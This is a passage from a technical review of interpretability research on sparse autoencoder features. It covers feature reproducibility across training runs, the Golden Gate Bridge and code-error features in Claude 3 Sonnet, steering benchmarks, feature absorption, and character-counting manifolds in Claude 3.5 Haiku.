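Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The comparison slightly favours features because each feature had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had 512. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examined larger models and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds.

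The two transformers shared an architecture and a dataset, so this is a modest form of universality. Other models provide some weaker evidence. Anthropic researchers had earlier found a base64 neuron in a model with a different activation function. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, includes one labelled "Arabic script characters" from Google's Gemma 2 2B and one labelled "various forms of the Arabic script" from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An OpenAI model generated both labels, so they still need testing.

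### Retraining only the autoencoder

If features belong to the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the features' detection weights and once using their directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30% of the features from a layer of Llama 3 8B met this test.

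Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found far fewer matches in Gemma 3 and Llama models. The table compares the results. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations on each token, while the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues used rely on a penalty.

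| Study | Model | SAE | Features that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 features | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 features | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | TopK, 16,384 features | 50–62% stable |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Penalty, 16,384 features | 76–81% stable |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3, Llama | TopK | 1–4% uniquely matched |

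These percentages are not directly comparable because the matching rules, models and SAE sizes differ. The amount of training data also affects how many features match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. SAEs trained on much less data already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full SAE, so an SAE with good reconstruction may still have features that another run would not find.

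Gerasimov and colleagues' results for penalty-based SAEs are reassuring about the Arabic feature, since fewer than 1% of those SAEs' features were unstable in their experiments. At a similar sparsity, however, these SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations than a TopK SAE did (83% versus 89%).

A convincing label does not show that a feature would reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It had no close counterpart in the other SAE, but its written description scored 0.865 out of 1 when an AI model used it to identify text that activates the feature.

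Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter less to the model's predictions. Removing some of them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features in different SAEs also occupied nearly the same region of the activation space. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs consistently recovered the other 80, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a region, the network may have a structure that every SAE detects but divides differently, much as one could divide the continuous range of curve orientations at different angles.

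Two features with similar directions may also be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features do the same thing by ablating each of them in image networks. If **δ** is the change in the network's output from ablating one feature and **δ**′ is the change from ablating its match, the error is

ε = Σ‖**δ**′ − **δ**‖² ⁄ Σ‖**δ**‖²

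where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25. For example, a match whose ablation had exactly half the effect in the same direction would just pass.

Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions. A simpler calculation, which does not run the later layers, shows why similar directions are not enough. The error in what the two features add to the layer itself is

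1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, which is above the limit although both similarities are high. Bricken and colleagues describe the ablation effects of the two Arabic features as consistent, but they did not measure the agreement in this way.

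## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

No equivalent of the Unicode proxy for Arabic script can detect references to a famous bridge, because a writer may name the bridge, describe it or call it "it". Anthropic's researchers faced this problem when they moved from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model in early 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) replaced the computational proxy with another language model's judgement and relied more on steering. Its best-known example is a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

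### Three sparse autoencoders

The team trained its SAEs on the running total of layer outputs halfway through Sonnet, where it expected to find abstract features. The running total is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training on it takes less compute. It also combines the contributions of all earlier layers, which helps if a feature is spread over several of them.

| Features in the SAE | Dead features | Features left |
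|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

A feature counted as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a few dead features may respond to something extremely rare. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE.

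Even the largest SAE lacked features for many concepts that Sonnet could use. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. The chance of a concept having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or about one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE.

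### A rubric in place of a proxy

To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, a description of a feature and passages in which the feature was active. Opus rated how well each passage fitted the description:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is vaguely related, or related only to text far from the active tokens |
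| 2 | It is loosely related to the active tokens, or related to text near them |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the active text |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports ratings of about 1,000 activations for each of four features, with some of the ratings checked by hand. Besides the bridge feature, these were features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. All four have simple descriptions, so they are not a representative sample.

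Every feature's strongest activations fitted its description well, and weaker activations fitted it less well. The strongest activations of the bridge feature were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The transit feature responded strongly to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Some of its weak activations came from repair instructions that explained which holes to put parts through.

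The team offered several explanations for this decline. The model may use activation size to represent confidence, or the feature may respond more strongly to central examples than to related ones. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, overlapping directions may interfere, or the description may be slightly wrong. These explanations imply different things about the label, and the ratings are not enough to tell which is correct.

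Opus rates whether a description fits the active text, so under this rubric a description that is too broad may score as well as the right one. The Unicode proxy did not have this weakness. "San Francisco landmarks" would probably also have scored high on the strongest activations, since the bridge is one. Only passages about other landmarks, where the feature is weak or inactive, could show that the narrower label is better.

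The team also tested whether single neurons could replace the features. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, the most similar neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature. The online post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is very high for a chance result, since correlations between simulated random activations stayed below 0.02. A correlation of 0.3 is far above chance, but a neuron with that correlation accounts for only 9% of the variance in a feature's activation, so it would be a poor substitute.

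### Other languages, images and the question of sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure sensitivity rigorously. They would have needed an unbiased collection of text about the bridge, but any method of generating such text favours some kinds over others. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it would be inactive on much of the text that researchers collected to match it. This problem gets worse as concepts become more abstract.

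"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports a basic check in which Sonnet processed the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. Any English in brackets was removed so that the English name could not cause the response. In every published example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in the sparse autoencoder.

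This rules out the possibility that the feature responds only to the English words. But the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article refers to its subject about as clearly as a text can, so the test is weak evidence about how the feature responds to passing mentions. The post suggests searching a large text corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence. This would be easy and would measure recall for at least the most obvious cases.

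The feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, just as CLIP's person neurons respond to both photographs and written names. The SAE's training data contained no images, so the SAE could not have learned to group pictures of the bridge with text about it. Sonnet itself must represent the two similarly, which is good evidence that the direction reflects something in the model and not just a regularity in the SAE's training text. However, the researchers picked the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so they do not show how often the feature responds to such pictures.

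### The objection about weak activations

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* mainly objects that the feature's name describes only its rare, strong activations. From Anthropic's chart, it estimates that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations were strong enough for the name to fit. At the median activation, the text scored 0 on Anthropic's rubric, meaning it was irrelevant to the bridge. This is a more serious problem than weak responses to Alcatraz or other bridges, because passages about those should score at least 1.

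The author also pointed out that the published examples make the problem hard to see. Anthropic's feature browser shows samples from intervals of activation strength that are equal in width. This makes strong activations look more common than they are, as it did for the curve detectors. Dividing the activations into ten groups with the same number in each would have shown how common the irrelevant ones are.

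The replies to the post mostly concern how much weak activations matter. One commenter proposed weighting each activation by its size, as the curve detector team had done, because removing small activations harms a model's predictions less than removing large ones. If, for example, 10% of a feature's activations concerned the bridge and were on average ten times as large as the rest, they would account for about 53% of the total activation. Similarly, Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations to mean much, and report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without greatly worsening the SAE's reconstruction.

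The same commenter noted that weak activations can still affect later computations. For example, if a later feature combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment, a researcher who understands only the strong activations will not understand what the later feature does when both inputs are weak.

The feature's specificity also depends on how rare text about the bridge is. If such text made up one token in a million, the estimated 10% of activations would be 100,000 times the share expected by chance. For the Arabic feature, this ratio was about 620, because Arabic is much more common. The objection therefore shows that the label is unreliable without a threshold, but not that the feature has little to do with the bridge.

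That matters most for monitoring, as with the Trump neuron. The post's example is shutting down an AI system when its code-error feature is active too often. This would cause many false alarms unless the threshold was high enough to miss some real errors. Steering avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the activation.

### Steering with the bridge feature

To steer Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues stopped the computation at the middle layer and used the SAE to split the running total **x** into a reconstruction and an error. They changed the chosen feature's activation in the reconstruction to a fixed value c, added the error back and ran the remaining layers on the result. If the feature has activation f(**x**) and direction **d**, this amounts to

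**x**′ = **x** + (c − f(**x**))**d**

They did this on every token, including those of the user's question. They set c to a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and for the bridge feature they used 10. If the highest activation were 6, c would be 60. They would then add 60**d** to a token unrelated to the bridge, with an activation of 0, and 55**d** to a token with an activation of 5.

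When asked about its physical form, the normal model answered that it had none because it was an AI model. In Anthropic's summary of the research, the steered model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body. It brought up the bridge in answers to almost any question. Anthropic then released a steered version to the public for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

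Templeton and colleagues consider this compelling evidence for their interpretation. They chose the label by looking at text where the feature was active, then predicted what would happen in conversations where it was normally inactive. As with the Arabic feature, the model's output is independent evidence for the label. But the published results are individual conversations, so they do not show how often the steered model behaved as predicted.

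### The code-error feature

Steering is a fairly easy test for a landmark feature to pass, because making words about the bridge more likely would produce much of the effect on its own. A feature for code errors, from the SAE with about a million features, allowed a more demanding test.

The researchers first noticed this feature on a Python function for adding two numbers, in which one variable was misspelled "rihgt". The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not in an English sentence, so it does not respond to spelling mistakes in general. Other inputs that activated it included division by zero, invalid inputs, attempts to add text to a number, and programs that ended with an error code. The team concluded that it represents many kinds of coding error, and suspects that other features represent further kinds.

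They then steered the feature in both directions.

| Code in the prompt | Activation set to | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function, adding 1 and 2 | 3 times the maximum | An error message |
| Function with the misspelling, adding 1 and 2 | −5 times the maximum | The answer 3 |
| The same, with a marker for a new line of code | −5 times the maximum | A corrected version of the function |

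According to the error message, Python could not add two whole numbers, which is false. In the second test, the normal model correctly predicted an error about the unknown variable.

The answer 3 is especially informative because a direction that represents coding errors cannot contain the sum of 1 and 2. The model must have worked out the answer from the rest of the prompt once the error signal was gone. But a simpler interpretation of the first two results is that the feature only controls whether the model predicts an error message. The corrected function supports the broader interpretation because the model fixed the actual mistake. This result is the weakest of the three, however, because it depended on the details of the prompt, as Templeton and colleagues report.

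A feature for addition gave a similar result. It was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function, but not on functions that multiply. When the researchers set the feature to five times its maximum activation while the model processed a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

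### What a forced value can prove

These forced values lie far outside the features' normal range, so the experiments provide limited evidence about ordinary text, as did steering with the Arabic feature. Templeton and colleagues usually needed such values to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active together with related features, and steering changes only one of them. Setting a feature to 100 times its maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

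The SAE's activations cannot fall below zero, so no text could produce a value of −5 times the maximum. Setting the feature to zero would have removed its contribution, but a large negative value pushes the model in the opposite direction. The second test in the table therefore does not show that the model would have ignored the bug if the feature had been set to zero.

Steering with a large value can also change the model's output through a direction other than the one under study. Suppose later layers respond to a direction **u** that has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the bridge feature's direction **d**. At its normal maximum, the feature would add one tenth of that maximum along **u**, which might have no noticeable effect. At ten times the maximum, it would add the full maximum along **u**. Steering could then succeed even if the later layers made no direct use of **d**.

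This possibility casts more doubt on the direction than on the label, because **u** would presumably also have to represent the bridge or something close to it. Anthropic found features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the San Francisco film *Vertigo* near the bridge feature. One could test how far the effect depends on the exact direction by steering each of these features at the same strength and counting how often the model mentions the bridge.

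Removing a feature while the model reads ordinary text tests the feature's normal role better than steering does. Templeton and colleagues did this with other features in Sonnet. They used an unfinished passage in which John asks to be alone, ending with the words "John feels", and removed each active feature in turn. Removing a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness had the largest effects on the score of "sad" compared with "happy". Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was only 0.12. A feature can therefore be strongly active without mattering much to the next token. This is a reason to be cautious about the bridge feature too, because the published evidence for its influence comes from steering.

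### Comparison with simpler methods

Researchers can also make a model talk about a bridge by simply asking it to. Another method is to average the model's activations over examples with a concept and over examples without it, then steer with the difference. Templeton and colleagues tested this method in seven cases where feature steering had worked, using only one or two examples of each kind. It worked about as well as feature steering in two cases and failed in five. They tuned the steering strengths by hand, and they acknowledge that the difference in averages might do as well as feature steering, or better, with more examples.

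Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a larger comparison on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of them with the concept and half without. In the steering test, the models answered ordinary instructions while a method tried to make them include the concept. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (l), and the overall score was the harmonic mean

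3 ⁄ (1/c + 1/i + 1/l)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, while a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A steered model that ignores the question to talk about the bridge would therefore score poorly.

They also tested how well each method detects the concept in text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

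| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

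The labelled SAE features did poorly at both tasks. The difference in averages, computed from more examples than Templeton and colleagues had used, now did better than the SAE features. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract content. The detection scores support this explanation. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs often contained a good detector under another label.

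However, better detection did not improve steering. This is even clearer for the linear classifier, which has one of the best detection scores and the lowest steering score in the table. A direction can therefore reliably indicate a concept and still be a poor way to introduce it into the output. ReFT-r1's success at steering is also no evidence that the model uses the chosen direction on ordinary text, because training selects that direction partly for its effect on the output.

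Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison was unfair to SAEs because of the labels. They labelled features of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. A feature counted as detecting a tag if it was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each match with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is:

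F1 = 2TP ⁄ (2TP + w·FP + FN), where w = π(1 − π₀) ⁄ (π₀(1 − π))

Of the posts with the tag, the feature detects TP and misses FN. FP is the number of false alarms. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference value fixed at 0.001. When 1% of posts have the tag, each false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss.

They removed rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. They fixed each feature at a value chosen separately for it, as Templeton and colleagues had done, whereas Wu and colleagues had added a multiple of the feature's direction. With tags from several of the sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA. In *AxBench*, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model, and labelled SAE features had scored below 0.2. Prompting still worked better than SAE steering.

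Part of this improvement comes from selection. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from a long list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag. Prompting also worked better with their simpler labels, so some of the concepts may have been easier. But selection would not have helped so much if a feature's activations were unrelated to its effects. When the researchers stopped selecting features for their effect on the output, steering got only modestly worse, so labels based on activations alone still predicted what most of the features would do.

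Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and do not recommend it for products. They think it is more useful for checking labels, because a label that reflects only the peculiarities of one dataset, as in the BERT illusion, should fail when researchers steer with the feature. That is a good reason to include steering among the tests, but it cannot replace a count of the feature's ordinary activations. Steering the bridge feature would have made the model keep bringing up the bridge just as much whether 10% or 90% of those activations concerned the bridge.

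## Features that cover only part of a concept: first letters and line lengths

Templeton and colleagues had no unbiased collection of text for measuring the bridge feature's sensitivity. First letters avoid this problem because a program can list every token that starts with a given letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to check SAE features and found that features that seem to respond to a letter are inactive on some words that start with it.

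### A gap at the word "short"

The team prompted Google's Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and recorded the model's activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that detects the letter from these activations. They then picked the SAE feature whose detection weights were most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's published Gemma Scope collection.

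No SAE detected first letters as accurately as the probes did. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many active features showed the reverse.

In one SAE from layer 3, feature 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't activate on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a probe classifies it correctly. The model's activations therefore contain the information, and the gap comes from the SAE.

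On "short", a different feature, 1085, is active. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other words, so it adds a similar amount along the probe's direction.

To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated features at the word "short". They measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Removing feature 1085 changed this difference far more than removing any other feature. This could have been due to something else the feature represents about the word, so they repeated the ablation but kept the part of the feature along the probe's direction. The effect almost disappeared, which is good evidence that feature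 1085 supplies the first letter of "short".

Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, a harmful form of feature splitting. Feature splitting occurs when one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In another Gemma Scope SAE, for example, one feature responds to words that start with a lower-case L and another to words that start with a capital L. Ordinary splitting does little damage to an interpretation, because a researcher can describe both features and combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because "starts with S" still looks like the right label and the exceptions follow no obvious rule. The Arabic script feature's gaps at "al-" fit the same pattern.

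### Why training favours the gap

Suppose a model adds a direction **s** to its activations for every word that starts with S, and a direction **h** for the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The activations for "short" are then **s** + **h**. An SAE with two features can reconstruct all these words perfectly in two ways:

| Directions of the two features | Activations on other S words | Activations on "short" |
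|---|---|---|
| **s** and **h** | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| **s** and **s** + **h** | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

If 10 of 100 S words are "short", the total activation is 110 in the first case and 100 in the second. Training penalises the total, so it favours the second. To make the S feature inactive on "short", the SAE can give it the detection weights **s** − **h**. These produce 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

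Many SAEs scale every direction to length 1. The second feature then needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41) on "short". The total is about 104, which is still below 110.

Chanin and colleagues prove this more generally for a pair of directions where one never appears without the other. If *p* is the share of inputs with both and *q* the share with the broader one alone, the average total activation is

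p(2 − δ) + q

where δ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so any amount of absorption lowers the loss. The proof assumes a particular form for the weights, but a small experiment gave the same result. An SAE trained on four independent directions recovered all of them. When one direction appeared only together with another, the SAE produced the absorbed solution.

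Absorption can also be partial. When the narrower direction appeared alone 5% of the time, the broader feature still activated on inputs with both directions, but at 0.67 instead of 1. In a real SAE, some weak activations may therefore come from clear instances of a concept that another feature has partly absorbed.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked at words whose first letter the probe classified correctly but on which none of the features for that letter were active. They counted a word as absorbed if ablating one feature had a much larger effect than ablating any other, and that feature's direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones and some they had trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those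 with fewer active features per token.

They consider their measure an underestimate. It leaves out words where several features together replace the letter feature, and words where the letter feature is still weakly active. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter information to a later token. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the SAEBench benchmark replaced the ablation with each feature's contribution along the probe's direction. This works in every layer, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the contribution.

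First letters are an unusual concept, and few applications depend on them. But the argument about the penalty applies to any concept with narrower cases, so there is no reason to expect the problem to be limited to spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

### SAEs designed to prevent it

If the penalty causes absorption, changing what training rewards should reduce it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose features have a fixed order. The loss includes

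Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**ₘ‖²

where **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features alone, and the sum runs over several values of *m*. The first few features must therefore work without the later ones. If an early feature for S words were inactive on "short", the smallest reconstructions would lose the first letter, and the loss would rise.

The team first showed the problem in ordinary SAEs, using a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not respond to "Lily", which had its own feature. Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) agrees that they reduce absorption substantially but concludes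 that they do not fully solve the problems of SAEs.

Other designs build the hierarchy in directly. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each broad feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the broad feature is active. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) require a narrow feature to be active only when its broad one is, but they argue that this is not enough and add a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction.

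The penalty can also have the opposite effect, with a shared feature replacing the narrower ones. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too, and calculates when it becomes the cheaper option. Suppose *k* narrower features are active together, each differing from the shared direction by an amount α. Using only the shared feature saves *k* − 1 penalties of size λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The two are equal at

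λ = α²k ⁄ (k − 1)

With three narrower features and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, the shared feature gives a lower loss, so the choice of λ matters here, as it did for the double curve detector.

### Measuring sensitivity with generated text

Most concepts, unlike "words that start with S", have no ready list of instances. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) therefore had a language model write them. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The feature's score was the share of the new passages that activated it. They gave GPT-4.1-mini no description of the feature, so a bad description could not lower the score.

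The researchers tested 2,061 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of these, 1,347 had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test. Among these well-described features, 82 (6%) were active on at most five of their ten new passages, and 23 (1.7%) on at most two. Chance explains some of this, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 80% would be active on five or fewer of ten passages about 3% of the time. But chance can hardly explain the 23 features that were active on two or fewer.

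To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, the researchers mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature with real examples and passages written for other features. Annotators who did not know which was which judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. The low scores therefore reflect gaps in the features more than bad writing by the language model.

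However, the test misses many gaps. Feature 6510 would probably score well, because few passages generated from its examples would contain "short". Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and features that needed more context than a short excerpt provides. This removed 79% of the features in the widest SAEs, and the remaining features are probably simpler than average.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. In a separate comparison, sensitivity fell with size in all seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. Reducing absorption therefore doesn't seem to be enough to stop features in larger SAEs from missing more instances.

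### Features that count characters

A label can also be accurate on every input and still leave out what the network is computing. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a case while studying how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would add ten, including its space and full stop. The model correctly predicts a line break. It must work out these lengths itself because its input is a list of tokens without character counts.

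The team used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, with 10 million features. Dozens of these features were active on text with line breaks, but reading the examples did not reveal how they differed. The team then wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and plotted each feature's average activation against the number of characters since the last break. Ten features had smooth peaks at different counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges became wider at higher counts.

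At most counts, two neighbouring features are active. As the count rises, one activation falls and the other grows, so their combined contribution moves gradually from one feature's direction towards the next. Together, the features therefore cover one continuous curve, much as the curve detectors' preferred orientations cover a circle. To see this curve, the team averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a twisting curve resembling a helix. The ten features alone reproduced it closely, with slight kinks near their directions. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold.

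The model stores the count along a curve, although a linear probe can predict it almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), which might suggest a single direction. Fitting 150 distinguishable positions along one direction would require activations of very different sizes, and the model's normalisation steps remove most of those differences. On a curve, the activations can stay similar in size while their direction changes.

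### Comparing the count with the line width

The curve also lets attention heads compare two lengths. A line-break token carries a representation of the previous line's width, which lies on a similar curve. A head transforms this representation and the one for the current count, and their dot product determines how strongly the head attends to the line-break token. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the product is largest when the current count is slightly below the line width.

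A simplified version with both curves on a circle shows why this works. Let each character correspond to 2 degrees, and let the head add an offset of five characters. For a count *i* and a line width *w*, the dot product is

cos(2° × (w − i − 5))

With 45 characters written, the result is 1 on a 50-character line and about −0.17 on a 100-character line. If the two lengths were represented along straight lines instead, the product would be proportional to *i* × *w*, which is 2,250 for the short line and 4,500 for the long one, although the long line has far more room left.

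One such head isn't precise enough. In one layer, a head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads with different offsets distinguished them. The heads' combined outputs formed a new curve for the number of characters remaining. Near its end, the model represents this number and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular spaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary computed from average activations ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time on real data.

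### Changing the count and disrupting it

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the space that contains it in one early layer and, for comparison, a random space of the same size. Ablating the curve's space raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break.

They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example. If **μ**ᵢ is the average activation at count *i*, the edit is

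**x**′ = **x** − **μ**₄₂ + **μ**_c

where *c* is the new count. They made the edit in three early layers, and adjusted the previous token to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. This is better evidence about normal behaviour than steering the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, because each substituted value is an average over real text. However, the published substitution uses a single prompt. Both experiments also act on the whole space, so they support the shared count more strongly than any of the ten features.

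The researchers then looked for inputs that would disrupt the count. Some of the counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of changes to computer code, they also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a changed section. The researchers predicted that "@@" would disrupt these heads in ordinary prose, and inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to "@@", and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break, to which it had originally given a probability of 0.79.

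Any odd insertion might have had this effect, so the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break but left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, mainly pairs used in code or as separators, such as "}}" and ">>". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. This strongly supports the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used it to find an error they would otherwise have had little reason to expect.

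### A correct label for the wrong unit

Checking feature 6510, the S feature, against a complete list of words shows that its label is wrong for "short", and the researcher can then look for the feature that activates on that word instead. The label "35 to 55 characters since the last line break" could have high specificity and high sensitivity, in which case a similar check would find no problem. But someone who knew only that label might look for a rule about lines of that length, even though the same heads compare counts and widths across the whole range. Gurnee and colleagues describe the feature-by-feature account as true but needlessly complicated.

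T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, while the larger GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7%, so the skill does not depend on size alone. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, average activations followed a smooth curve, and individual SAE features peaked at different character counts, such as about 62 for one Llama feature. The automatic labels for these features often sounded plausible but left out their connection with position.

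T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so these results show where the information is but not how the models use it. The results also come from a single line width. On 150-character lines, a feature that peaks after 62 characters also peaks with about 88 remaining, so either could be the better label. Varying the width, as Gurnee and colleagues did, shows which label fits.

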